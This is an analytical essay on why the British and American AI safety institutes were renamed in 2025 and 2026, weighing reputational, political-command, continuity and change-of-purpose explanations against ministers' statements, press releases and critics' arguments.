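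Ministers also changed their emphasis to suit their audience. The UK government's press release of 14 February 2025, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, promised growth, protection from criminals and a separate agreement with Anthropic, whose chief executive spoke of "secure deployment". Ten days later Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science and technology committee. He explained which other programmes dealt with bias, and warned that risks might come from AI models themselves as well as from people misusing them. The press release had not mentioned risks from the models themselves. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, had already reported in Fortune that the institute no longer seemed to be concentrating on AI "running amok". Kyle may have been answering such criticism, or he may have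 thought an expert committee would care more about this danger than the general public. His written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), made the same day as the letter, repeated the warning and added, for foreign readers, that American companies had led the way on security risks and that Britain would share its research with allies.

Lutnick's wording also varied. In his official statement, he attacked censorship. That evening, at a black-tie dinner for the AI industry, he called the centre "a standards place" where people would go voluntarily, according to Washington AI Network's *Commerce Secretary Lutnick Announces New Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025).

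### Why a weak agency would give up the moral claim

Suppose an institute publishes two reports in the same month. One finds that a chatbot gives lower marks to schoolwork written in a regional dialect. The other finds that a model with its safeguards removed can guide a chemistry student through a difficult step in making a nerve agent.

Civil society groups would see the dialect report as the institute doing its moral duty. A legislator who agreed with Cruz would see officials telling companies what their products may say. The developer could dispute the definition of fairness, since several exist and a system often cannot satisfy them all at once. A university could also have run the same test on the public version of the chatbot, so the institute would have taken a political risk to do work that others could do.

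The nerve agent report carries much less political risk, because neither party wants chatbots to help poison people. Critics could still dispute how much the model adds to what a student could learn from textbooks, but that is a technical argument, and winning it would raise the institute's standing with experts. Few bodies outside government could have produced the report, so it would also give the institute the uniqueness that, in Carpenter's theory, protects an agency.

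The two reports also matter to people with different amounts of power. A minister can close the British institute and a developer can refuse to hand over an unreleased model, but the Ada Lovelace Institute can do neither. Rimkutė's review of the research concludes that agencies deal first with the threats that could hurt them most. If so, a small institute should protect its standing with ministers and developers and accept some anger from campaigners.

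On this account, dropping work on bias helps the institute more if the people in power notice. Most ministers and legislators will never read a technical evaluation, but they will see the institute's name in a budget document or a headline. A new name shows them that the institute has dropped the disputed subject, even if they wrongly thought it was the institute's main work.

An agency's reputation also includes beliefs about its past, and British officials tried to change those too when they announced the new name. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said that its focus "from the start has been on security", and Kyle told Parliament that the new name matched priorities the team had "always focussed on". But the founding paper had listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the first subjects for evaluation, and Meyer reported that the institute had invited grant applications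 on societal harms. If people accepted the officials' account, the institute would not seem to have given up anything.

The different words the two countries chose also fit the argument. The American centre belongs to NIST, which does not regulate and has claimed a "longstanding reputation" for building trust in technology through standards and measurement. "Standards" linked the centre to a reputation much older than the centre itself. "Security" alone would have been awkward, since Lutnick had just accused earlier officials of using national security as a disguise for censorship. The British institute sits in a ministry created only in 2023, which had little reputation of its own. The established organisations closest to the institute's work were the National Cyber Security Centre and the defence ministry's laboratory, and Kyle named both as partners.

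### The letters that stayed

Both 2025 names kept the letters AISI, though the American one put a C in front. Teodoro and An, in *A Model and Experimental Evaluation*, treat an agency's name as a brand that can give the agency political influence if people think well of it and weaken the agency if they don't. An institute that wanted to drop a disputed word but stay recognizable to developers and researchers would try to keep its initials.

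There is little evidence that Britain chose the new name to keep the old initials, since "security" and "safety" begin with the same letter. The American case of 2025 is slightly stronger, because "AI Standards and Innovation" also abbreviates to AISI. A House bill introduced in 2024 would have lost those initials by calling the body the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability, as MacKenzie reported for Americans for Responsible Innovation in *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit*. But the Commerce Department advertised the 2025 change as a break with the body's predecessor, which makes it less likely that it kept the initials to preserve the predecessor's credibility. Carvao (2025), writing for Harvard's Kennedy School, saw a deeper change of national priorities behind the "one-letter shift".

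The October 2026 name is better evidence. Applying President Trump's "Super Intelligence" order mechanically would have produced the "Center for SI Standards and Innovation", or CSISI. Somebody instead rearranged the whole title to give CAISSI. Such a clumsy title is hard to explain unless its author wanted to stay close to the old initials. This suggests that by then someone thought the name CAISI was worth preserving, though it is unclear whether that person worked at the centre or above it.

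### Predictions that evidence could refute

If concern for reputation caused the renamings, several other things should be true.

1. The institutes' own language should have changed before any minister told them to change it. Officials who watch their audiences would notice that "safety" was causing trouble and begin to write "security" or "standards" in reports and job advertisements. If the vocabulary changed only on the day of the announcement, they were probably following orders.

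2. Officials should describe the same institute differently to different groups. This is a weak test, because nearly every politician adjusts a speech to the room, and Kyle and Lutnick both did so. Identical wording for everyone would count against the theory, but varied wording counts only slightly in its favour.

3. The words should have changed more than the work. The institutes should have kept testing for weapons and hacking, with much the same staff and methods, and given up mainly the contested work on bias and speech. A large change in staff, budget or research topics would point to a real change of policy.

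4. The new audiences should have given something in return, such as money, earlier access to models, classified information or a more secure legal position. An institute whose budget fell and whose access stayed the same would have made a bad bargain, or no bargain at all.

5. The losses should be concentrated among groups that cared most about the moral dimension. Campaigners against discrimination should have withdrawn more than computer scientists who judge the institutes by their technical work. If technical staff left in large numbers over the name, the institutes misjudged their audiences or had little say in the change.

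6. Similar bodies in countries where no powerful party objects to "safety" should have kept the word. If they dropped it at the same time, the cause was probably something they all shared, such as a change in the technology or pressure from abroad.

The first of these comes closest to distinguishing an agency that is managing its own reputation from one that is carrying out instructions. The third is ambiguous by itself, because a minister who wanted an easy headline would also change the name and leave the work alone.

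### Weak points

The institutes were only one to two years old and had no long record like those that protected Carpenter's agencies. In 2024 the American institute did have a varied group of supporters from both parties, which is roughly what Carpenter recommends, but they did not save the name, possibly because they cared more about the function. When the British change was announced, Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said that "the title above the door may change, but the work needs to go on". In June his organisation took the same view of the American change, which MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* presented as the core mission continuing under a new name. Politicians can more easily rename an institute when its supporters will accept the new name.

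The institutes also probably did not choose their new names. Civil servants rarely pick the name of their own agency. Kyle presented the change to Parliament as his own decision ("I am renaming"), and Lutnick acted under the president's direction. Carpenter wrote about bureau chiefs who persuaded their superiors to adopt their plans, and nothing in these announcements shows officials doing that. *What's in a name? The politics of name changes inside bureaucracy* examined more than 17,000 observations of units inside German, Dutch and French ministries between 1980 and 2013, and found that changes of government and of ideology made new names more likely. Both institutes are units of this kind, and both changed names within months of a new government taking office.

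The direction of the British change is harder to explain by party ideology. A Conservative government had included bias in the institute's remit, and a Labour government removed it, although one would expect Labour to be more sympathetic to work on discrimination. Pressure from an outside audience, with Washington the obvious candidate, would explain this better. But ministers may have felt that pressure without any official at the institute being involved. In that case, the explanation concerns the reputation of a minister or a government, and the institute only benefits or suffers from it.

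Carpenter's point about agencies with a single clientele is also a reason to doubt that the bargain was wise. The American centre now describes itself as industry's main contact in government, which makes it easy to dismiss as captured by industry. The British institute's partners in defence and policing value secrecy more than academics do, and it may find it harder to impress scientists with work it cannot publish.

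Anyone explaining a renaming can also pick a convenient audience after the event. Kyle told Onwurah that the new name matched "public expectations of an organisation like the Institute", but he cited no survey. In the United States, a poll mentioned in Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) found that 79% of Americans considered AI safety more important than having the most advanced models. The poll came more than a year later and from another country, but it gives no sign that ordinary people disliked the word "safety". The audience that did dislike it was much smaller, made up largely of American politicians.

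The "Super Intelligence" name fits the theory worst. Trump imposed the term on the whole executive branch and thought the technology had a branding problem, so the centre's standing with its audiences cannot have been the reason. The centre's officials may have had some influence over the initials, but not over the term for the technology.

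## Three other explanations of the renamings

Three explanations other than reputation need fewer assumptions. A politician may have picked the name, with the institute following orders. The institute may already have been working on security, so its old name no longer fit. Or the government may have changed its mind about what the institute was for. Peter Kyle's announcement of the British change contains some evidence for each.

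### Political command

President Trump's "Super Intelligence" order is the best evidence for political command, and it fits the reputational explanation badly. According to the text printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, agencies must write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in their correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents. The executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old terms wherever the order applies, though existing regulations and contracts keep their wording. NIST complied within a day. Its general page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), had its new title by the afternoon of 30 September.

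The order also applied to bodies with no stake in the argument about safety. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reports that the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office became the Super Intelligence Office, with a new logo and web address, while its programmes and dealings with contractors continued. The office had never had "safety" in its name, so the troubles of the AI safety institutes cannot explain its renaming, whereas a presidential order explains both cases.

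Trump had his own audiences in mind. He signed the order hours after hosting nearly two dozen Silicon Valley leaders for lunch, and the Hindustan Times described the order's aim as improving the public's increasingly negative view of AI. He told reporters that "Artificial Intelligence is like fake news", according to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*. The order gives a different reason, that the technology has outgrown a term coined 70 years ago, but neither reason concerns the needs of the centre's staff.

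The American change of June 2025 looks similar, though the evidence is thinner. The Commerce Department said it was made at the president's direction. Five days earlier, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) had reported that name, citing two unnamed sources. One of them had seen an early draft of the press release, which gave the body largely the same responsibilities as before, including international work. So the planned name apparently changed from "Safety and Leadership" to "Standards and Innovation" in less than a week.

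The late-May draft is hard to square with any of the other explanations. If "safety" had become a liability, the draft would probably have dropped the word, and if the government had decided on a new purpose, the draft would probably have included it. The simplest reading is that politicians or their staff were trying out names for a body whose duties they meant to leave roughly unchanged. But the sources were anonymous, and nobody has said who wrote the draft. An official at NIST might have proposed "Safety and Leadership" and been overruled, which would still be a case of command.

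The institute was too weak to fight over its title. Axios reported that it had narrowly escaped large cuts by DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting drive. Its successor has had little more control over its own affairs. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, according to the Associated Press. At about the same time, Lutnick invited two White House officials to manage the centre jointly, according to a Reuters report carried by Channel NewsAsia. An agency with the autonomy Carpenter describes would have had supporters who could make such treatment politically difficult.

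Political scientists have found this sort of renaming elsewhere. *What is a Name For?*, by Bezes, Fleischer and colleagues, treats the names of ministries and their units as a way for politicians to show that they are responding to a problem. A minister may lack the money or parliamentary time for a new programme, but a new title costs almost nothing and takes effect at once. *What's in a name? The politics of name changes inside bureaucracy*, a study of German, Dutch and French ministries, found the matching pattern after changes of government. SC Magazine UK, a trade publication on computer security, simply presented the British institute's new name as something that came with the new government.

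In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said that he had "instructed" the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, and that Britain rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists". Earlier that week, Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, where Vice President JD Vance said that he had not come to talk about AI safety. Meyer thought that the British government was falling into line with Trump. If Meyer is right, the institute was responding to Kyle, who was himself responding to Washington.

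Command explains who announced a name, and often when, but not the choice of word. The explanation would have fitted just as well if Lutnick had announced a Center for AI Safety and Leadership. Explaining why a politician preferred "security" or "standards" requires something else, usually one of the other explanations. A British minister's "I am renaming" is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because ministers present their department's decisions as their own, whoever first suggested them.

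The administration was not very thorough about removing the word "safety" either. NIST ran an AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group of outside organisations that took part in its AI work. ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026) reported the consortium's change of name on 29 May 2026, almost a year after the institute was renamed. Politicians determined to remove the word would probably have done so sooner.

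If politicians chose the 2025 names for an audience, that audience was more likely to be companies, party colleagues or, for Britain, the American government than voters, who have shown no sign of disliking the word "safety".

### Continuity

Ian Hogarth and Peter Kyle both said that little had changed. In the UK government press release, Hogarth said that the institute's focus had been on security "from the start" and that it had built a team of scientists to evaluate serious risks to the public. Kyle said that the work of the institute "won't change". On this view, the old name had been somewhat misleading about what the institute was, and the new name corrected it.

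Hogarth was well placed to know because he had chaired the taskforce that became the permanent institute and stayed on as chair. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* records that the taskforce's advisory board, with members "from national security to computer science", moved across with him. The taskforce had already spent four months building a team to evaluate frontier models. The people and their main method were therefore in place before the word "safety" entered the name, and the security specialists were there from the beginning.

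The findings that Kyle cited in Munich also show that the institute was working on security before it was renamed, since its staff had produced them under the old name. He said that models had performed at PhD level on sets of chemistry and biology questions for the first time, and that every model the institute tested had safeguards that a determined user could evade. The abilities most relevant to national security had been rising for 18 months, a period that began under the taskforce.

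Continuity also covers the loss of human control over AI, which many people would call a safety issue rather than a security one. Kyle told the conference that the institute's scientists "want to understand how AI could undermine human control", and that losing control of advanced systems would be catastrophic. Meyer's article, which doubted that the institute still cared about this danger, first appeared the night before the speech. Kyle's warning to Chi Onwurah ten days after the speech repeated a point he had made in Munich, so it is unlikely to have been a concession to critics. The institute later started a research project on AI behaviour and control with its Canadian counterpart, Amazon, Anthropic and civil society groups. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists Yoshua Bengio among the project's advisers.

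The American centre had defenders of the same kind. MacKenzie pointed out that NIST's work on evaluating frontier AI began under the first Trump administration, so a Republican government had no reason to see all of it as a Biden project. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that the centre would pay more attention to the potential of commercial systems while still evaluating their safety and vulnerabilities. CIO Dive quoted Lutnick as saying that the change would help his department to "identify vulnerabilities and threats" in American and foreign systems, which is close to what the old institute did.

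The British announcement was inconsistent about whether the institute's work was changing. In Munich, Kyle used the present tense, saying that the institute's staff "are not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination", which implies that nothing was being given up. The press release of the same day used the future tense, saying that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech", which implies that the institute was giving something up. The government also called the change a "reset" and announced a new team to study the criminal use of AI. A new team is compatible with an unchanged focus, but "won't change" and "reset" are hard to reconcile in the same press release.

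The programmes on bias that Kyle mentioned to Onwurah were the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing discrimination by AI systems, and his department's work on AI assurance (methods of checking that systems are fit to use). The institute's original remit also included bias, although these programmes might mean that it had never needed to do this work. Hogarth's claim is therefore correct only if he meant that security took up most of the institute's time.

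Even the modest version does not explain the date. If "Safety" had been the wrong word since 2023, ministers could have corrected it at any time, but they did so in the same week as the Paris summit. The explanation is even weaker for the United States. The American body tests whether models can help with chemical weapons, and "Standards and Innovation" describes that work less accurately than "Safety" did, so accuracy alone cannot explain the choice.

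### A change of purpose

Some critics think the new names accurately reflected a change in policy, and they object to that change. In their view, both governments had decided to put growth, competition with other countries and defence ahead of protecting the public.

Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics*, argue that the American renaming reflected a change in priorities. They see two rival ideas of what AI governance is for, one concerned with long-term risk and public accountability, the other with innovation, speed and national competitiveness. The original institute followed the first. It started from the premise that "beneficial AI depends on AI safety", and its tasks were to develop standard measurements for frontier models, work with other countries on reducing risks, and improve the science of testing. They argue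 that Lutnick moved the institute to the second idea when he complained about censorship and regulation.

They also found a likely source for the new design. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to turn the institute into a single "front door" to the government, so that companies would not have to deal with many agencies and different state laws. In June the Commerce Department announced a centre that would be industry's "primary point of contact". The two ideas are very similar, but single contact points are common in government, so this one may not have come from OpenAI.

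Their other evidence comes from 10,068 comments that people and organisations sent to the White House about its planned AI policy. Carvão and his co-authors classified the comments and found that 41% of those from large technology companies favoured accelerating AI development, while almost 94% of those from civil society focused on fairness, accountability and safety. They conclude that the government ignored civil society. The two groups did differ, but most of the large companies' submissions did not favour acceleration. People who respond to a government consultation are also not a representative sample of the public, and comments on national AI policy give little indication of what the centre's staff should do.

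Carvão's first reaction had been milder. On 4 June 2025, the day after Lutnick's announcement, he wrote that the emphasis had moved "from safety to secure innovation". He found Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory because Lutnick promised both to uphold national security standards and to free innovators from them. A month later, he and his co-authors described a pivot between opposed visions. The later argument relies mostly on OpenAI's submission and Lutnick's statement, which were both already public when he wrote the first piece, so his interpretation had changed more than his evidence.

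Later documents give the critics stronger evidence than the new names do, because they set out the work to be done. The American centre's current task list, on the NIST website, includes assessing the state of international competition in AI and ensuring American "dominance" of international standards. In May 2026, according to ANSI, the renamed consortium took on promoting AI developed in the United States, along with measurement and adoption. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal and policy institute, told the Associated Press that the administration was treating the safety of models as a national security matter that called for secrecy, which he thought overshadowed the risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

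The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, published *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) on the day of Kyle's speech. In discussing the British renaming, the group argued that governments had come to see AI as a form of national power, and that "safety" had become a partisan word because it had stretched to cover emotional harm. It said the British institute would now study only harms with a clear perpetrator, such as fraud or a cyberattack. The group compared this to worrying about who is flying an aeroplane but not whether the aeroplane is safe. An AI system might fail in a water supply, an electricity grid or a financial market without any criminal being involved.

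The comparison is a good one, but Kyle answered part of it in his speech. He said that risks might come from the models themselves, and he mentioned their use in critical infrastructure. However, he listed no work on ordinary breakdowns, as opposed to systems that escape control, so the Center for AI Policy still has a complaint on that narrower point. It did not object to the word "security" itself, and thought American officials could adopt it too, provided that their institute kept studying technical failures as well as misuse.

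A remark Kyle made in Munich, which drew less attention, may be better evidence of a changed purpose. He said the government could not discuss the results of the institute's tests publicly but would share them with allies. In 2023 the founders had promised publicly accountable evaluations. Some secrecy was always likely for tests involving weapons, so the difference is one of degree, but reporting to allies before the public still reflects a different idea of whom the institute serves.

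Tony Rost raised a similar worry in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*. He asked the same six questions of six AI governance systems or models and graded each answer as strong, adequate, strained or failing. On legitimacy, he asked whether a body publicly justifies its decisions in terms that the people affected could reasonably accept, and he graded the British institute "strained". Besides its lack of a founding law, he cited two changes of mandate in 15 months and the exclusion of bias and wider social harms, which in his view raised the question of whose concerns it served.

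Rost says that the grades are one analyst's judgement and that another might disagree. He also grades the EU's AI Act as "strained" on legitimacy, although he considers it the most democratically authorised AI law in the world, so the grade does not single out the renaming. The institute would have lacked a law of its own under any name. Rost's account of the two shifts is more useful. He says the mandate narrowed from broad safety to national security before the new name made this official. If so, the purpose did change, but Kyle could still truthfully say in February 2025 that the work would stay the same.

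In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) explain why critics fear this kind of change, though their subject is military AI. They argue that talk of an arms race with China lets developers decide how much danger is acceptable, and that governments then adopt systems that older engineering rules would have kept out of service. They prefer the approach of Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of nuclear risk analysis, who thought experts should measure a risk and society should decide whether to accept it. But they also accuse the "AI safety" movement of replacing the exact terms of safety engineering with vague ones. If they are right, "safety" had lost much of its protective meaning before either government dropped the word from its institute's name, and the public lost less in the renamings than Carvão and his co-authors suppose.

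The main difficulty for all these critics is that security work also protects the public. A test that helps stop chatbots from assisting with toxins makes everyone safer, whichever ministry paid for it. Kyle argued that businesses will use AI only if they trust it, so security leads to growth. The critics have to show that the two goals competed for the same staff and money and that the public lost out, which statements about priorities can't establish.

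### Where the explanations overlap

Governments may also have copied one another. The Center for AI Policy anticipated this possibility when it wrote that American policymakers might be tempted to follow the British example. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) discuss both renamings alongside the international summits, whose names changed from "Safety" to "Action" to "Impact", but they think each change had its own cause.

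More than one explanation can apply to the same renaming. Command can accompany a change of purpose, since a president who wants a laboratory to help American companies will probably also order it to change its name. Command can also be combined with reputation. Officials may suggest a safer word to a minister, who then announces it, or a minister may pick the word to protect a body he wants to keep. Reputation is part of the explanation only if someone was thinking about the institute's standing and not just the politician's.

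The continuity and reputational explanations are harder to tell apart, because testing for weapons and hacking risks continues under both. If the continuity explanation is right, the institute had little work on bias to drop, whereas the reputational explanation requires the institute to have given up something that was causing it trouble.

Continuity and a change of purpose can't both explain a single project, but they could both be true of an institute with many projects. It could have kept its chemists at work while it closed its research on discrimination. Both could also be true at different times, as Rost's sequence implies, if ministers or managers narrowed the work in 2024 and the name was changed to match in 2025. The two countries may also have different explanations. Continuity seems more plausible for Britain, where the new word at least describes the work, and command seems more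 plausible for the United States.

The table shows what each explanation predicts. "Either" means that the explanation is consistent with either result.

| Observation | Reputation | Political command | Continuity | Change of purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposed the name | Officials, or a minister protecting the institute | A politician, with officials carrying it out | Anyone who noticed that the old name was wrong | A politician, as part of a wider policy |
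| The institute's own vocabulary before the announcement | Already moving towards the new word | Unchanged | Already matched the new word | Moves when the policy does |
| Work before the announcement | Included disputed subjects such as bias | Either | Almost all on weapons, hacking and crime | Included real effort on social harms |
| Work after the announcement | Testing continues and disputed subjects go | Either | Almost the same | Staff and money move to growth, defence and competition |
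| Bodies with no quarrel over "safety" | Keep their names | Change if the order covers them | Change only if their work has moved | Change if the new policy covers them |
| What the institute gains | Money, access or protection | Nothing in particular | Nothing in particular | Resources tied to its new tasks |
| When a new politician takes over | Name stays while the same audiences matter | Name may well change again | Name stays while the work does | Name changes if priorities change |

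## Who chose the new names and when the language began to change

The reputational explanation is strongest if officials at an institute proposed its new name, and weakest if a politician picked the name and the officials complied. Public documents rarely show which happened, since ministers sign what other people draft. But they record who claimed a decision and what reason that person gave, and older documents show which words an institute was already using. The "Super Intelligence" renaming of 2026 is the most clearly documented, so it is a useful standard for judging the two changes of 2025.

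### The order of September 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14434 on 29 September 2026, and the White House posted the official page for the order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), at 5:17 that afternoon, Washington time. NIST retitled its general page on AI within a day, but the page still linked to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a guide for organisations that build or use AI, under the old name. The order allows this because it does not require agencies to alter historical documents.

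NIST also made clear that it was following an instruction. Mondaq, a website that republishes legal briefings, quoted a notice in which NIST said it was updating its communications to include the new term "as directed".

The order never mentions the names of offices. Its list of covered texts, as printed in the Hindustan Times, ends with "other non-statutory documents", so each department had to decide whether the order applied to its job titles and nameplates. The State Department decided that it did. DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026), in *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications*, reported that an internal cable applied the new wording to emails, speeches, websites and official titles, but not to legal language or historical records. The Pentagon took the same view when it renamed its AI office.

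Trump told reporters, "We're using the word super because the other word is a fake word," according to Tom's Hardware. He credited the change to "the biggest, the smartest, the greatest people" in the field, probably meaning the technology executives who had just had lunch at the White House. Elon Musk adopted the term in Trump's presence. If the executives did suggest it, they influenced the president directly, and the centre still had no part in the choice.

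The centre's description of its own work changed very little. Lutnick's statement of June 2025 listed six tasks, and NIST now lists the same six with "SI" in place of "AI". The only other substantive change is that "NIST staff" has replaced two mentions of the Information Technology Laboratory, another part of NIST. The list still uses the future tense, saying that the centre "will serve" as industry's main contact more than a year after Lutnick first announced it. An older report on the same page keeps the initials CAISI. This is what one would expect if officials were substituting a word because they had to.

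The centre's title did more than substitute one term for another, since it puts innovation ahead of standards and adds the word "advancing". Several people could have chosen that wording. The order made Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, responsible for proposing the new legal definition, and it charged the cost of publishing the order to the White House office he directs. Officials may therefore have written it there. Lutnick had also invited Kratsios and another White House official to help manage the centre. Channel NewsAsia carried a report that the White House planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to its own premises, where they would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

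The centre had no permanent director to argue about its title. The last one had resigned after a few months, according to the Associated Press. So Trump chose "Super Intelligence", and someone at the centre, NIST, the Commerce Department or the White House chose the rest. Concern for the centre's reputation could have influenced only the part Trump did not choose.

### Kyle's announcement in Munich

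Peter Kyle announced the British change at the Munich Security Conference on Friday 14 February 2025, but the news was out before he spoke. Meyer's article in Fortune appeared at 7:01 p.m. New York time on 13 February, one minute past midnight in London, a time typical of embargoed press releases. Computer Weekly's *Government renames AI Safety Institute and teams up with Anthropic* also described the speech as still to come.

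Officials could hardly have organised the agreement with Anthropic, the criminal misuse team and the work with the defence ministry's laboratory in the few days after the Paris summit. Ministers had probably settled most of these plans before Vice President Vance spoke there, which weakens the idea that Britain changed course in reaction to his speech.

This does not rule out American influence. Trump had rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI a few weeks earlier, as Meyer noted, and British ministers could guess what his administration would think of an AI safety institute. The British package took months to prepare, but the name could have been chosen in the final week, since the American institute's planned title changed within five days in 2025.

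Kyle connected the decision with the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the growth programme that the government had launched in January 2025. In his written statement to Parliament on 24 February, he argued that the plan would make Britain richer through AI, that none of this was possible without dealing with the risks, and that national security would remain a driving principle of the government's approach. "That is why I am renaming our AI Safety Institute," he concluded. The conclusion does not follow very closely, because in the government's own 2023 definition, "safety" already meant dealing with the risks of AI. Kyle's argument is a good reason to have an institute, but it gives little reason to rename it.

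On the same day, Kyle (2025) explained the change in his letter to Chi Onwurah and promised to put a copy in the libraries of both Houses. The press release, the letter and the statement differ slightly in wording.

| Text | Date | Reason for the new name | On bias and freedom of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press release, as Computer Weekly reported it | 14 February 2025 | It reflects the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications | The institute will not focus on them |
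| Letter to Chi Onwurah | 24 February 2025 | It better reflects that focus, and it matches public expectations | The institute will not focus on them, and other programmes in the ministry deal with them |
| Written statement to Parliament | 24 February 2025 | It better reflects the institute's remit and its long-standing priorities | The institute's work "doesn't centre on" them, and other programmes deal with them |

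All three texts list the same dangers in the same order, from chemical and biological weapons through cyberattacks to fraud and child sexual abuse, so they probably come from the same draft. The published texts don't show whether the institute's own staff or a press officer wrote that passage.

Meyer asked the government on the day of the press release who would monitor bias now that the institute would not, but had received no reply when his article appeared. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told him it was unclear whether the government still had a plan. Ten days later, Kyle answered the question in both texts by pointing to his ministry's other programmes. So critics seem to have influenced how Kyle described the decision, but they did not change it.

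Kyle mentioned public expectations only in the letter. This was the closest he came to giving a reputational reason, because it implies that a name should fit what people believe such a body is for. He presented it as his own view of the institute and did not attribute it to its staff.

Kyle's phrase "I am renaming" may not mean that he chose the name himself, because he used "I" loosely. In the letter he wrote that "I have also launched" the criminal misuse team, while in the statement of the same day "the Institute will also launch" it. His one stated instruction to the institute, on testing models from any country, concerned its work and would have made equal sense under the old name.

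### The British institute's own vocabulary

If the institute's officials were protecting its reputation, they should have started to prefer "security" in their own writing before Kyle announced the new name. Some evidence points the other way. The International AI Safety Report, for which the institute was to provide the secretariat, still had "Safety" in its title when it came out in 2025, no more than weeks before the change. Kyle cited the report by its full title on 24 February, in the texts that explained why the institute no longer used the word. But the title is imperfect evidence of the institute's intentions, because the institute could not choose it alone.

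According to Meyer, the institute invited grant applications on social harms such as AI manipulating public opinion, or reinforcing social biases when transport or emergency services use it. Officials who wanted to distance themselves from these subjects would probably not have advertised for research on them.

The founding paper had also used security language, so officials could have preferred either word from the beginning, but the change on record came from a minister on a particular day. Ian Hogarth insisted that the focus had always been on security, but he also called the new criminal team and the "deepening partnership" with the national security community "the next stage", which suggests that some change was under way.

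Rob Reich, a political philosopher at Stanford, had spent most of 2024 at the American institute. In a March 2025 talk, *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, he said that the British institute's new name was, as far as he could tell, "a kind of branding difference without anything deeper down below" (Reich, 2025). He had dealt with the network of similar bodies abroad, but he was commenting on the British decision from outside.

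By his own account, Kyle made the decision, and in these texts neither he nor Hogarth credited the institute's staff with the idea. Hogarth's public support suggests that he was content with the change, though he might have said the same things if he had argued against it in private. Most likely, Kyle or someone advising him chose a word that already described much of the institute's work. This looks more like a ministerial decision, made easier by continuity in the institute's work, than like one of the bureau chiefs Carpenter describes winning over a superior. That interpretation would change if, for example, an internal email showed that someone inside the institute had suggested the word to Kyle's advisers.

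### Lutnick's statement of June 2025

In the United States, the official texts of 2025 attribute the decision to Lutnick and President Trump. According to the Commerce Department's statement of 3 June, Lutnick was announcing "his plans to reform" the institute "under the direction of President Trump". NIST (2025) used almost the same words that month in slides for its Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, a panel that advises the laboratory, and claimed no part in the change. The slides are weak evidence, because agencies normally repeat their department's wording whoever had the idea.

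Unlike the documents of 2026, the statement cites no published order. Cabinet secretaries often credit the president for their own decisions, and "direction" could mean a specific instruction or only a general wish for less regulation. Accounts from the same day also disagree about what Trump wanted. The Washington AI Network, which hosted Lutnick at dinner that evening, wrote that the president was "closing" the institute, while the Commerce Department described a reform.

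The wording looks hurried. In the statement announcing the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Lutnick promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", using the same word for the burden he wanted to lift and for the new centre's purpose. The statement mentions "safety" only in the institute's old name, but "security" appears throughout, in both Lutnick's quotation and the list of tasks. Someone who read only the tasks might have guessed that the Americans had chosen the same name as the British, the AI Security Institute.

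Five days earlier, the planned title had included "Safety." Axios, which reported that title, wrote that the institute had been bracing for changes since Trump took office and that the administration had left it out of the Paris summit. According to Axios, the institute's identity and purpose were changing while Trump, cabinet secretaries and Congress worked out their AI strategy. Axios did not include the institute's staff among the people deciding. The Commerce Department did not immediately answer Axios's question about the name.

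Lutnick explained the choice of "standards" only at the dinner. "So let's embrace what we're great at," he said, which is a kind of reputational argument. He may have been repeating advice from NIST officials, who had the most to gain from a title based on their own speciality. He may equally have thought of the reason after the name was chosen, since he spoke a few hours after the announcement.

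### Security language before the American change

Reich's talk is the best evidence of how people inside the American institute thought about their work before the change of government. He joined in April 2024 as roughly its fifth employee, on loan from Stanford, and left on 17 January 2025, a few days before Trump's inauguration. By his account, the institute existed mainly to design and run tests that companies had agreed to in voluntary commitments, which the White House negotiated with them in 2023. The companies agreed to let the government test new models before release, chiefly for risks to national security such as biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks. The tests would also cover autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself without human help.

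The institute's public vocabulary was broader. Carvão and colleagues quote two premises, that beneficial AI depends on safety and that "AI safety depends on science". Reich similarly describes the first of the institute's three lines of work as advancing the science of AI safety. The other two were developing tests and spreading good practice at home and abroad.

In late November 2024 the institute helped to launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco, with ten initial members. Trump had won the presidential election earlier that month. The institute's officials could have used the launch to drop "safety" from its name before the new government arrived, but they did not. This is only weak evidence against the reputational explanation, because their partners in other countries had the same word in their names and changing the title then would have been awkward.

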